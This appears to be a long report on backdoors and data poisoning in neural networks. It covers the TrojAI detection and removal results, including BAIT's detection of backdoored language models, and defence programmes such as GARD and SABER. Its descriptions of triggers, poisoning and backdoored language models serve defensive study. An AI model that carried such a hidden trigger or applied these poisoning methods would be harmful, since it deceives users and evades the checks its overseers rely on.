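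An index above 2 conventionally counts as a detection, but it does not show that a model is more than 95 per cent likely to have a backdoor, as both papers state. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when mask sizes follow a bell curve. Even in a clean model, about 2.3 per cent of labels would then have masks small enough to score above 2 by chance. If the labels were independent, a clean model with 100 labels would have at least one such label about 90 per cent of the time. Real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, but the index is still safer for ranking models than as a probability.

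The search can also produce a "trigger" for a label that nobody poisoned. In a test on CIFAR-10, *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that one reconstructed trigger looked like an actual aeroplane, so adding it to a picture made the model answer "airplane". The paper adds that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

### Making the search faster and more selective

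The TrojAI teams put much of their effort into making scans faster and reducing false alarms. Running a full search for every label is slow, so a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed K-Arm, which gives most of the computing time to labels whose masks are shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with Neural Cleanse and another earlier method.

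Object detectors made the search much harder, because each picture contains many boxes that a trigger could affect. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while NIST allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds. It follows only the boxes that respond most strongly and restricts the trigger to a polygon.

To reduce false alarms, the team checked whether a reconstructed trigger merely copies the ordinary difference between two labels. Suppose two people in a face database differ only in their noses. A search will find that painting Brian's nose onto Alex makes the model label the photograph "Brian", but that isn't a backdoor. Their tool, Ex-Ray, compares the internal features that the trigger changes with those that separate the two people's genuine photographs, and discards the trigger if the two sets largely overlap. Reese and colleagues report that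 this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent.

Text needs a different search because nobody can make a word slightly darker. One of the team's methods, DBS, lets the search use a blend of words. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ inside the model, the blend is

$$\sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where the search adjusts the values $z_i$. At a high temperature $T$ many words contribute, which makes gradual improvement possible. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one word. The method lowers the temperature in stages, because a search that starts low gets stuck on words that don't activate the backdoor. PICCOLO, a related method from the same team, reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

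All these methods assume a small, consistent trigger. A team at Indiana University proved that the difference between a backdoored model's behaviour and a clean model's grows with the share of inputs on which the trigger works. A trigger that still works when slightly altered departs from the assumption, but it also covers more inputs, so it should be easier to detect. This should help defend surveillance systems slightly, since sunglasses used as a trigger have to work under different lighting and from different angles. However, researchers in the programme also developed GRASP, a method of strengthening attacks, which got past the standard search.

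### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's stored numbers without running the model. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a simple sign in the last layer of many image classifiers. Each label has its own row of weights there, and a label's score is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights in its row. The attacker's label has to win for pictures of every kind once the trigger is present, so positive weights accumulate in its row. If $W_{cj}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to label $c$, the team calculates

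$$S_c = \sum_j W_{cj}$$

for every label and tests whether the largest total is an outlier. The bright pixel in Gu and colleagues' digits has a similar effect on a single weight.

Most teams used a more general method. They summarised each layer with simple statistics, such as its largest and average weights, and trained a classifier on the statistics of models known to be clean or backdoored. Checking models is fast once the classifier is trained. A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) needed about ten minutes to check all the models in one malware round, although the object-detection models of February 2023 took 34 hours.

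Comparing weights directly is harder than it sounds, because two models can behave identically and store their numbers in a different order. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of two successive layers, $\sigma$ is the function applied between them and $P$ is any reordering of the units, then

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x).$$

One group of researchers sorted each layer's weights by size so that their order would match across models. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit-recognition models trained from random starting weights. In models that began as copies of one pretrained network, the order already matched, and sorting discarded useful information. The ROC-AUC for one such set of models fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

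Weight analysis becomes less reliable as models grow, since a large model has more weights in which to hide a backdoor. Suppose a trigger must raise one label's score by 1, and weights that act together share the change equally. If there are ten weights, each must change by 0.1, which may stand out, but if there are 10,000, each changes by only 0.0001, which is too small to distinguish from the normal differences between models. Larger models also have more numbers to summarise, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and these are expensive to train.

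The ICSI team found that detection did get worse with model size when they kept the dataset and trigger the same. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this result because the models also differed in design. They add that an easy task makes detection harder still, since a model much larger than its task requires has many spare weights. Even when weight analysis works, it gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, while trigger reconstruction produces a patch or phrase that the buyer can try out.

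### Scores by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that the programme's teams list under each approach. The numbers of models refer to the secret test set.

| Round | Type of model | Test models | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 | no figure |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 144 | 0.91 | no figure |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 288 | 0.92 | no figure |
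| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | 0.93 | no figure |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 504 | 0.95 | no figure |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 384 | 0.92 | no figure |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 360 | 0.92 | no figure |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
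| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 240 | no figure | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | no figure |

Trigger reconstruction was the more consistent approach. Weight analysis clearly won in September 2022 but lost by a clear margin five months later, when the models came from a wider range of datasets and designs. The column headings are approximate. The perfect score listed under trigger reconstruction for game-playing agents came from a detector that measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's choices, without reconstructing a trigger. Some of the weight-analysis scores are the best of several versions of one method.

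Neither approach worked well on models that detect malicious network traffic, so the image results may not be a reliable guide to other kinds of model. Reese and colleagues write that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that teams had to do significant work each time they moved to a new domain.

The testers also tried to find out which image models were hardest for detectors to judge. In the February 2021 round, detectors did worse on backdoored models that had trained unusually quickly or were less accurate on poisoned pictures. The effect of the poisoning rate (the share of pictures with the trigger), which would matter most to a defender, is unclear. The analysis first reports that backdoors became harder to detect as this rate rose, but its conclusion lists models with a lower rate among the difficult ones. The analysis covered about 300 models out of some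 900 million possible combinations of settings, so the contradiction may be due to too little data.

Combining detectors from different teams improved results. For the December 2020 round, the testers fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into one classifier. Its cross-entropy, for which lower is better, was 0.148. That was 0.08 to 0.23 lower than the scores of classifiers restricted to a single team's detectors. Different methods evidently missed different models, so a buyer would benefit from running several.

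### Detectors that learned the round

The testers took detectors from three successive image rounds, from August 2020 to February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two. Many did well only on the round they were built for, although all three rounds involved the same task. One team's entry for December 2020 scored well on that round's models but poorly on those from the other two. The Purdue team's later entries did better on other rounds' models than its earlier ones, but even they were only reasonable on one of the other rounds.

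Some detectors had memorised the published examples. Three of the Purdue team's early entries for February 2021 were very good on the public models and poor on the secret ones. The next entry did worse on the public models but well enough on the secret ones to meet the target. Without the secret test sets, the earlier entries would have looked better.

Detectors did about as well on the second secret set as on the first, so the testers found no sign that teams had exploited their repeated submissions. The scores are therefore fair measurements of how the detectors performed in each round. They are weaker evidence of how a detector would perform on a model from an unknown supplier, because that model may have a design, a task and a trigger that no round included.

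### Backdoors that nobody planted

Detectors also flagged clean models as backdoored, and often the same ones. In the first 12 rounds, between 1 and 14 per cent of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. Researchers at the Applied Physics Laboratory suspected that these models had natural triggers.

In the March 2021 round, half of the 36 most misjudged clean models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. The reviews may have contained accidental patterns, or they may just have differed so much from the other datasets that the detectors misjudged models trained on them.

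The misjudged models also tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs designed to fool it. This fits poorly with the natural-trigger explanation, because the Purdue team reports that natural triggers are common in models *without* adversarial training. Perhaps the training removes some natural triggers but also changes models in other ways that mislead detectors. The programme did not establish the cause.

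To test the idea, the laboratory's researchers tried to create patches that would fool the traffic-sign models from September 2022. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger by accident. On clean models, it found patches that worked quite often. But none of those similar to the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. The researchers concluded that natural triggers had probably not distorted the programme's scores.

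The distinction is harder to make when a detector reconstructs triggers imperfectly. The planted triggers ODSCAN recovered often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and patches on clean object detectors can work more than 50 per cent of the time. Success rate alone can't separate the two in that range, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each bounding box.

A natural trigger can be an ordinary object in the scene rather than a patch. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. If schools in the training data often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, the model may classify a base with a pitch as a school. An adversary who knew this could build a pitch on a base to disguise it. Fields's example of the man who always wears a hat shows the same problem.

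The laboratory's researchers then measured such effects in a real model, which they had trained on a public collection of over a million satellite images in about 60 categories. It was right 67 per cent of the time. For each category, they compared the error rate in images with some property, such as the hour they were taken, to the error rate in images without it. If the model made $m$ errors in $n$ images of the first kind and $m'$ in $n'$ of the second, the score was

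$$z = \frac{\dfrac{m}{n} - \dfrac{m'}{n'}}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(\dfrac{1}{n}+\dfrac{1}{n'}\right)}}, \qquad p^{*} = \frac{m+m'}{n+n'}.$$

Scores above about 2 or below about $-2$ are unlikely to be chance in a single comparison. For the category "military facility", images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 scored $-14.3$ compared with the rest. Images from map zones 36 to 40 scored $-15.5$, with fewer errors inside those zones than outside them.

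The researchers picked the most extreme result from many possible time windows, which exaggerates the score, but a magnitude of 14 is too large to explain that way. The score alone does not measure the size of the effect, because $z$ also grows with the number of images. If about half of the answers were wrong, $-14.3$ could mean a gap of 32 percentage points with 1,000 images on each side, or 10 points with 10,000.

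The zone and hour effects may also be a single effect. Zones 36 to 40 run from 30 to 60 degrees east, which includes much of the Middle East, and imaging satellites tend to pass over a place at a similar local time each day. If the recorded hours are in universal time, the hour may simply indicate the region. The researchers' method assumes that such properties are independent, so it would not reveal this link.

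An adversary cannot easily choose when a satellite passes, but might schedule activity for the hours when the model is weak. Trigger reconstruction should raise a false alarm when a natural trigger is a small visible feature, because the search cannot distinguish a natural shortcut from one an attacker planted. Effects like the time of day may also cause false alarms, but this is still a hypothesis. The researchers proposed to test it by checking whether models with larger scores get more false alarms.

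The cause of a weakness may matter less to a buyer than the weakness itself, because the model is unsafe either way. The cause matters more to an investigator, who might wrongly accuse a supplier of sabotage when the weakness was an accident.

### Perfect scores on twelve language models

The perfect scores in the April 2024 round seem surprising because the programme itself concluded that large language models are a "security crisis" for which traditional detection is obsolete. The winning methods succeeded by searching for something other than the trigger. A trigger could be any phrase, so the Purdue team's BAIT looks for the text the attacker wants the model to produce.

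BAIT tries each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of that text. It feeds the model a set of ordinary prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each followed by the text so far, $w_1,\dots,w_k$, and averages the probability of the next token:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p\big(w_{k+1} \mid x_i,\, w_1,\dots,w_k\big).$$

Normally the average is low, because different prompts call for different answers. But a backdoored model has learned the attacker's sentence as a unit, so once it has the first words, it tends to finish the sentence whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT reports a backdoor if a whole sentence scores above 0.9.

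The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, including three OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's public service and could not inspect. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and text together. SRI International, another contractor, also scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round. Its method looked for passages whose endings were far more probable after their beginnings than on their own, a sign that the model had memorised the passages.

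The round's secret test set had only 12 models. If six were backdoored, a detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six above the clean models, so these results are unlikely to be luck. But one wrongly ordered pair would have lowered the score to 0.97, and a test of 12 models would probably miss a failure that occurs in one model out of 50.

The attacks also suited BAIT, which depends on the backdoor producing a fixed sentence. All the backdoored models in the round had learned to give one, made of 5 to 20 random words. BAIT would probably have more trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, which differs each time, or one that makes it switch to German, like Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Reese and colleagues also warn of triggers that are abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores do not contradict their pessimism, which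 is about these cases.

Searching image models is similarly difficult when the trigger is more elaborate. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on a vision transformer whose backdoor responds only when several signs occur together. The search found large patterns that could force almost any label, so the attacker's label no longer stood out. When the researchers restricted the search to small patches, the ones it found did not activate the backdoor. The search also required so much computation that they covered only 100 of the model's 1,000 labels.

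TrojAI's largest models, at 9 billion parameters, were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Its "agents" moved through simulated worlds, avoiding lava, for example. No round tested language-model agents that run commands on a computer, so the programme's results don't cover the backdoors Hu and colleagues planted in such agents.

### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Discarding every suspicious model is expensive, so in 2024 TrojAI added rounds on removal. Success required weakening the backdoor without damaging the model, and NIST combined the two in a score it called fidelity:

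$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and clean accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, fidelity is $0.90 \times 0.95$, or about 0.85. For a model that was clean to begin with, the first factor counts as 1.

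Removing a backdoor can be straightforward once the defender has reconstructed its trigger. The defender adds the trigger to ordinary examples, keeps the correct answers and trains the model a little further on them. The Purdue team used triggers reconstructed by DBS to reduce the attack success rate on text models from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent.

Other methods don't require the defender to know the trigger. Pruning deletes units inside the network that seem to be part of the backdoor. SEAM first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels, to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. It then restores that ability by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

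The results for image classifiers were encouraging, with SRI's method doing much better than simple pruning. Pruning had a fidelity of only 0.52 in the June 2024 round, and after it, clean models were right only 51 per cent of the time. SRI's method compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, without changing the model's weights. One version rejects suspicious pictures and had a fidelity of 0.79. The other corrects the activity before the model produces its answer. With this version, attacks succeeded 7 per cent of the time and clean accuracy stayed at 96 per cent or more. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

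However, SRI had trained this method on 288 traffic-sign models from an earlier round, half of them backdoored, using pictures with and without the triggers. A defender facing a new kind of attack has no such collection. The method also worked less well when the reference pictures came from a different source than the model's own data. In one comparison, this raised the remaining attack success rate from 18 to 29 per cent.

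Removal barely worked on language models. For these, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best fidelity in a table of results from late 2024 was 0.52. This overstates the method's success, because leaving a clean model untouched earns full marks, and the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. Doing nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43.

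The best treatment reduced the triggers' average success rate from roughly 80 per cent to 66 per cent, by the same averages. Another entry reduced it to 40.5 per cent, but its models then answered only 25 per cent of the exam questions correctly, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and write that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

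## What the Army Research Office and other defence agencies have funded

Like IARPA, the US Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran or paid for their own projects on backdoors. Their announcements, budget requests and contract notices show what they wanted, how much they planned to spend and which tools they received. These documents are poor evidence that any system in use is protected, because an agency can complete a programme without anybody installing the results.

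### A nine-month grant and a competition

The Duke University project that the Army publicised in January 2020 was small. The Army Research Office paid for it through a scheme that gives investigators up to $60,000 for nine months, according to the U.S. Army.

Two members of the team, Ximing Qiao and Yukun Yang, had won the defence category of a 2019 competition called HackML. Each competing team received 12,840 pictures, ten of each of 1,284 people. The pictures of a few of those people contained an attacker's hidden trigger. The teams had to work out which people's labels the attacker had targeted, where in the picture the trigger was and what it looked like.

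The Duke software tested every label and flagged those that produced an unusually strong response. It then located the trigger and reconstructed its shape and colour. In one example, it produced two connected ovals in front of the eyes. A comparison with the original photographs showed that the trigger was a pair of sunglasses.

The competition did not require teams to remove the backdoor. Qiao told Duke University that once the trigger is known, it should be simple to remove the backdoor by retraining the model to ignore the trigger. He and his colleagues had already done roughly this in an October 2019 paper.

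### Recovering a range of triggers

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, began with a weakness of trigger reconstruction, which usually looks for a single pattern. They planted a backdoor using a three-by-three-pixel pattern and ran the search several times from different random starting points. Each run found a different trigger. The model had learned to respond to a range of related patterns, many of which worked better than the original.

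This makes removal unreliable, because a defender who reconstructs one pattern and trains the model to ignore it may leave the attacker's original pattern working. With a checkerboard trigger, for example, the model also responded to the checkerboard's negative and to patterns in between, so retraining it on the negative alone might not stop it responding to the others.

The team's method, MESA, tries to recover the whole range. It trains a second, small network $G$, the generator, to turn random numbers $z$ into triggers. Image generators normally learn from examples, but a defender has no examples of working triggers. MESA therefore pastes each generated trigger onto clean pictures and runs the backdoored model on them. If $F$ is the probability that the model then gives to the suspected label, the generator is trained to minimise

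$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) \;-\; \alpha\, \hat{H}(G).$$

The first part is zero when the triggers are strong enough to reach a chosen threshold $\beta$. In the second part, $\hat{H}$ estimates how varied the generator's triggers are, and $\alpha$ sets how much that variety counts. If $\alpha$ is too small, the generator keeps producing a few nearly identical triggers, and if it is too large, many of the triggers don't work.

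Qiao and colleagues trained separate generators with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Raising the threshold excludes weaker triggers until only the strongest remain. To repair the model, they pasted generated triggers onto about 1 per cent of a set of clean pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the model a little further.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10. There are $2^9 = 512$ black-and-white patterns of nine pixels, but only 51 remain after discarding those that are rotations, reflections or negatives of another. They planted all 51 in turn, and the attacks succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time on average. The search easily identified the attacker's label, since triggers generated for that label worked more than 94 per cent of the time on average, and those for the other nine labels less than 6 per cent.

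After retraining with the best threshold, the original triggers worked 3.4 per cent of the time on average and 5.9 per cent in the worst run. Retraining with the attacker's real trigger, which a defender would not normally have, gave an average of 2.4 per cent. The older approach, which uses a single reconstructed trigger, did about as well on easy patterns, but in its worst run the attack still succeeded more than 51 per cent of the time. The repair did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

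These are good results under favourable conditions. The defender knew the trigger's size and had 8,000 clean pictures. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and none of the triggers was a real object on a face. Neither the Army nor Duke mentions the paper in its account of the grant, but the shared authors and the description of the funded software make it likely that the software used the same method.

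### A search of the model or of the database

FedScoop reported that the Army was paying for software to "mine through" its databases and detect backdoors in them. The method in the paper instead examines a trained model using some clean images, without inspecting the training data.

A filter such as spectral signatures can remove poisoned records before the developer trains the final model, whereas MESA can only repair a model that has already learned the backdoor. MESA leaves the poisoned records in the database, where they can affect the next model.

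Still, the press description was partly right. The search identifies the attacker's label and gives a rough picture of the trigger, so somebody with access to the database would know where to look. In the competition's dataset, finding one suspect label would have cut the number of pictures to inspect from 12,840 to ten.

### Whether the method is "very scalable"

Fields, the Army programme manager, called the team's solution "very scalable", but FedScoop, which quoted her, gave no measurements to show that it would work on a database of half a billion images.

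She has a point about the number of images. Training on more pictures of the same people doesn't make a search of the finished model take longer. The number of people is a bigger problem, because the software repeats its search for every label. If one search takes a minute, the competition's 1,284 labels would take about 21 hours. Half a billion pictures at ten per person would mean 50 million labels, which would take one processor 95 years.

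That estimate is pessimistic in some ways. With about 470 pictures per person, as in Chen and colleagues' dataset, there would be about a million labels, and the search would take two years. The searches can also run in parallel, so 1,000 processors could search 50 million labels in about five weeks. Methods like TrojAI's K-Arm would save more time.

Adding processors doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one clean label in 1,000, it would produce about one false alarm in the competition and 50,000 in a database of 50 million people. A very large face-recognition system may not have a fixed list of labels, since many compare the features of two faces instead of choosing a name.

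Helen Li, who led the Duke project with Yiran Chen, told FedScoop that the search becomes "exponentially" more complex as image quality improves. The number of possible patterns does grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Nine black-and-white pixels allow 512 patterns, and 36 allow about 69 billion.

MESA doesn't try patterns one at a time, so its running time need not grow as fast as the number of possible patterns. But its generator had to produce only 27 numbers, three colour values for each of nine pixels. A pair of sunglasses covering 60 by 20 pixels would require 3,600. Qiao and colleagues left larger triggers, and triggers of unknown shape, to future work. The published results therefore support Fields's claim only weakly.

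### The Army's part in TrojAI

By the time of the competition, the Army Research Office was already seeking proposals for a far larger effort. It issued the *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) with IARPA, and the document lists a programme manager from each agency.

The announcement explains why a military office worried about poisoned databases chose to inspect models. It lists three obvious defences: securing the training data, cleaning it, and protecting the finished model from tampering. It argues against relying on them because modern datasets can contain a billion records collected from the public, too many to clean or monitor, and because many developers start from a model someone else has published.

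The research office therefore barred detectors from looking at the training data or records of the training, and from comparing the model with a copy known to be clean. It also wanted detectors to find triggers such as a sticky note on a sign, which looks different from every angle and in poor light. Qiao and colleagues later tested MESA on a simpler kind of trigger, which could appear anywhere in a picture but always consisted of the same nine pixels.

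The announcement described a two-year effort whose later stages would probably test detectors on 1,000 secret models at a time. The programme ran for much longer, and the largest secret test set in its published results had 504 models.

The Army Research Office used the term "data poisoning" more narrowly than most researchers do, only for attacks that make a model generally ineffective.

### What the Army is asking for now

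The Army Research Laboratory, which includes the research office, invites proposals through a standing announcement. The announcement is open until November 2027, according to SAM Daily's *DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research* (2023). The laboratory lists the topics on a website and changes the list as needed.

The Army Research Laboratory's *Current Research Topics for the DEVCOM ARL BAA For Foundational Research* (2024) lists Fields as the contact for a topic on intelligent machines that operate for long periods in unfamiliar and possibly hostile places. The topic calls for, among other things, learning methods that can cope with "potentially malicious input" meant to disrupt learning. It does not mention backdoors or large databases.

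The concern is related, though, because these machines would keep learning after the Army deployed them. An adversary could then poison them by controlling their inputs, without access to the original training data. Most documented poisoning outside laboratories, such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay, affected systems that kept learning after deployment.

An Army organization outside the research office has asked more directly for work on training data. In March 2026 the Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey invited companies to propose ways to identify data poisoning and make deep-learning algorithms more resilient. It also wants methods for developing and certifying the datasets used to train and test AI (*Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). The applications include image recognition and decision-making.

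Completeness is one of the properties the centre wants certified, but certifying it alone would not rule out poisoning. A face database could contain every required person in every kind of lighting and still include 57 photographs that show glasses and are labelled with a false name. The centre is accepting initial proposals until March 2031, so the call is evidence of what the Army lacks and wants, but not that it has chosen a method.

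### GARD and its targets

DARPA's main programme on attacks against machine learning was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. When DARPA launched the programme, it argued in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that existing defences protected against particular attacks and failed against others. GARD was supposed to produce defences that work against broad classes of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and better ways of testing them.

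DARPA's formal call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out 48 months of work in three phases. Research teams could work on data poisoning, on attacks against finished models, or on both. DARPA encouraged teams developing defences to cover backdoors and planned to add them to the tests in the second phase.

DARPA set numerical targets based on how much accuracy a defence recovers. Let $A_0$ be a model's accuracy without an attack and $A_1$ its accuracy under attack with no defence. Let $A_{\text{new}}$ be its accuracy under attack with the new defence and $A_{\text{old}}$ with an existing one. The two scores are

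$$\frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_1}{A_0 - A_1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_1}{A_{\text{old}} - A_1}.$$

In the second phase of the programme, DARPA wanted defences for images to recover more than 70 per cent of the accuracy lost to an attack, and more than twice as much as an existing defence recovered. By the end of the programme, they were to exceed 95 per cent and three times as much. For example, suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent, an existing defence restores it to 38 per cent, and a new one restores it to 66. The new defence has recovered 56 of the 80 lost points, compared with 28 for the existing one, so it reaches both second-phase thresholds but does not exceed them.

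For sound and video, the final target for the second score was 100. A new defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack destroyed, so it could score 100 only if the existing defence recovered about 1 per cent of the loss or less. A high score would therefore depend as much on how weak the old defence was as on how well the new one worked.

For a backdoor, the scores are informative only if testers calculate them on pictures containing the trigger. DARPA also listed the number of poisoned records an attack needs as a measure of interest, but set no target for it.

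Some of GARD's rules limit how far its results apply to military systems. DARPA described it as basic research and excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems. Teams had to test their defences against published attacks rather than invent new ones, although the testers would add more as they appeared. Defences that pass such tests may still fail against a capable adversary, who has no reason to publish its attacks. Qi and colleagues' adapted attacks, which the Army Research Office helped to fund, illustrate this risk.

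### Armory and the other tools

GARD's clearest products are testing tools, which DARPA released to the public. One of them, Armory, is a software platform on which researchers can test a defence against known attacks under different conditions. It relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that began outside GARD and that the programme extended. According to DARPA (2021), the library covers poisoning as well as attacks on finished models.

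The other two tools have less to do with training data. APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. Google Research contributed a collection of defences known to be broken, so researchers can practise finding the faults. Bruce Draper, who led GARD at the time, compared this openness with cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them.

A common platform makes defences easier to compare because researchers can run several against the same attack. But the results cover only the attacks and defences that researchers choose to test.

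DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, lists these tools but gives no scores against the 2019 targets, so it is hard to tell from the summary how well GARD's defences handled poisoning.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had given some of its tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the rest of the department adopt AI and could adapt the tools to military needs. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending.

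Turek's examples were all attacks on finished models, such as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. He did not say which tools the office had received or whether any dealt with poisoned data. The transfer gave a military office access to some of GARD's work, but showing that anyone applied it would require records from the users of particular systems.

### SABER and the battlefield

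A year later, DARPA wrote on the programme page for *SABER* that the security risks of battlefield AI systems, which GARD had left out, "remain largely unknown". It lists data poisoning among the risks that researchers have confirmed in theory but nobody has demonstrated in military operations.

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) will build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. DARPA announced a single 24-month phase in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, said there was no well-developed way to test AI systems already on the battlefield.

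Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective contractors that the red team would combine attacks on AI with hacking, electronic warfare and physical deception. His diagram of a typical system marks eight points where an attacker could interfere. For example, an attacker could break into the database and poison the data, or arrange the physical surroundings so that sensors collect poisoned data. An attacker could also tamper with the model directly, after which a backdoor trigger or deceptive patch can cause a failure during a mission.

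The diagram covers more than the exercises are likely to test. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Both exercises use systems that other teams have already developed, and the plan for each is to manipulate the data the AI uses to perceive its surroundings. To attack the training data, the red team would need to poison it before the developers trained the model, or the model would have to be retrained during the exercise. Bastian's slides don't indicate that the red team will have either opportunity.

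Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. DARPA scores the red team with

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed to half its speed has $P = 0.5$. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights $\theta$ add up to one. The aim is to raise $R$ 10, 20 and then 40 per cent above its value in the first experiment.

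$R$ can rise because an attack takes less time and has a lower cost, even if it does no more damage. Suppose the three parts count equally and the first attack has $P = 0.5$, $T = 0.8$ and $C = 0.8$. Their average is 0.7, so $R$ is about 1.43. If a later attack slows the vehicle to 30 per cent of its normal speed and has $T = C = 0.6$, the average is 0.5 and $R$ is 2, an increase of 40 per cent. The team would get the same score if the vehicle still ran at half speed and the time and cost both fell to 0.5.

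The score also does not measure whether the vehicle has become safer. In the slides, $1/R$ stands in for security risk, but it gets smaller as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a lower value would mean higher risk.

The public record of SABER's spending is more definite. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). It awarded Lockheed Martin $4,699,075 on the same day, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The three awards total about $12.6 million, roughly 200 times the maximum value of the Duke grant.

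If the 24 months began with the February awards, SABER will run until early 2028. The public may never see its most useful findings, because Bastian plans to keep part of the work classified. That is understandable, since a list of ways to disable an American drone would help an enemy, but outsiders will probably have to judge the programme by its budget and stated aims.

### Advice on securing the data itself

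The clearest official advice on training data came from security agencies rather than from these research programmes. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, together with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. The agencies warned about split-view and frontrunning poisoning, the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues had measured, and advised organisations to track where their data comes from and verify it with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures.

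This is sound advice for data that an organisation collects and stores itself. For images downloaded from the web, strict hash checks have the drawback that Carlini and colleagues measured. Neither hashes nor signatures can detect a label that was false from the start.

### Where the priorities differ

The table compares the research efforts by the kind of defence they sought. A dash means the agency's published description does not list that kind of work as an aim.

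| Effort | Checking data sources | Filtering records | Robust training | Inspecting models | Red-team testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke grant, Army Research Office | – | Described in the press, absent from the paper | – | Main aim | – |
| TrojAI, IARPA with the Army Research Office | Excluded | Excluded | – | Main aim | – |
| Fields's research topic, 2024 | – | – | One of several aims | – | – |
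| Armaments Center call, 2026 | Certifying datasets | Identifying poisoned data | Resilient algorithms | Explaining a model's answers | – |
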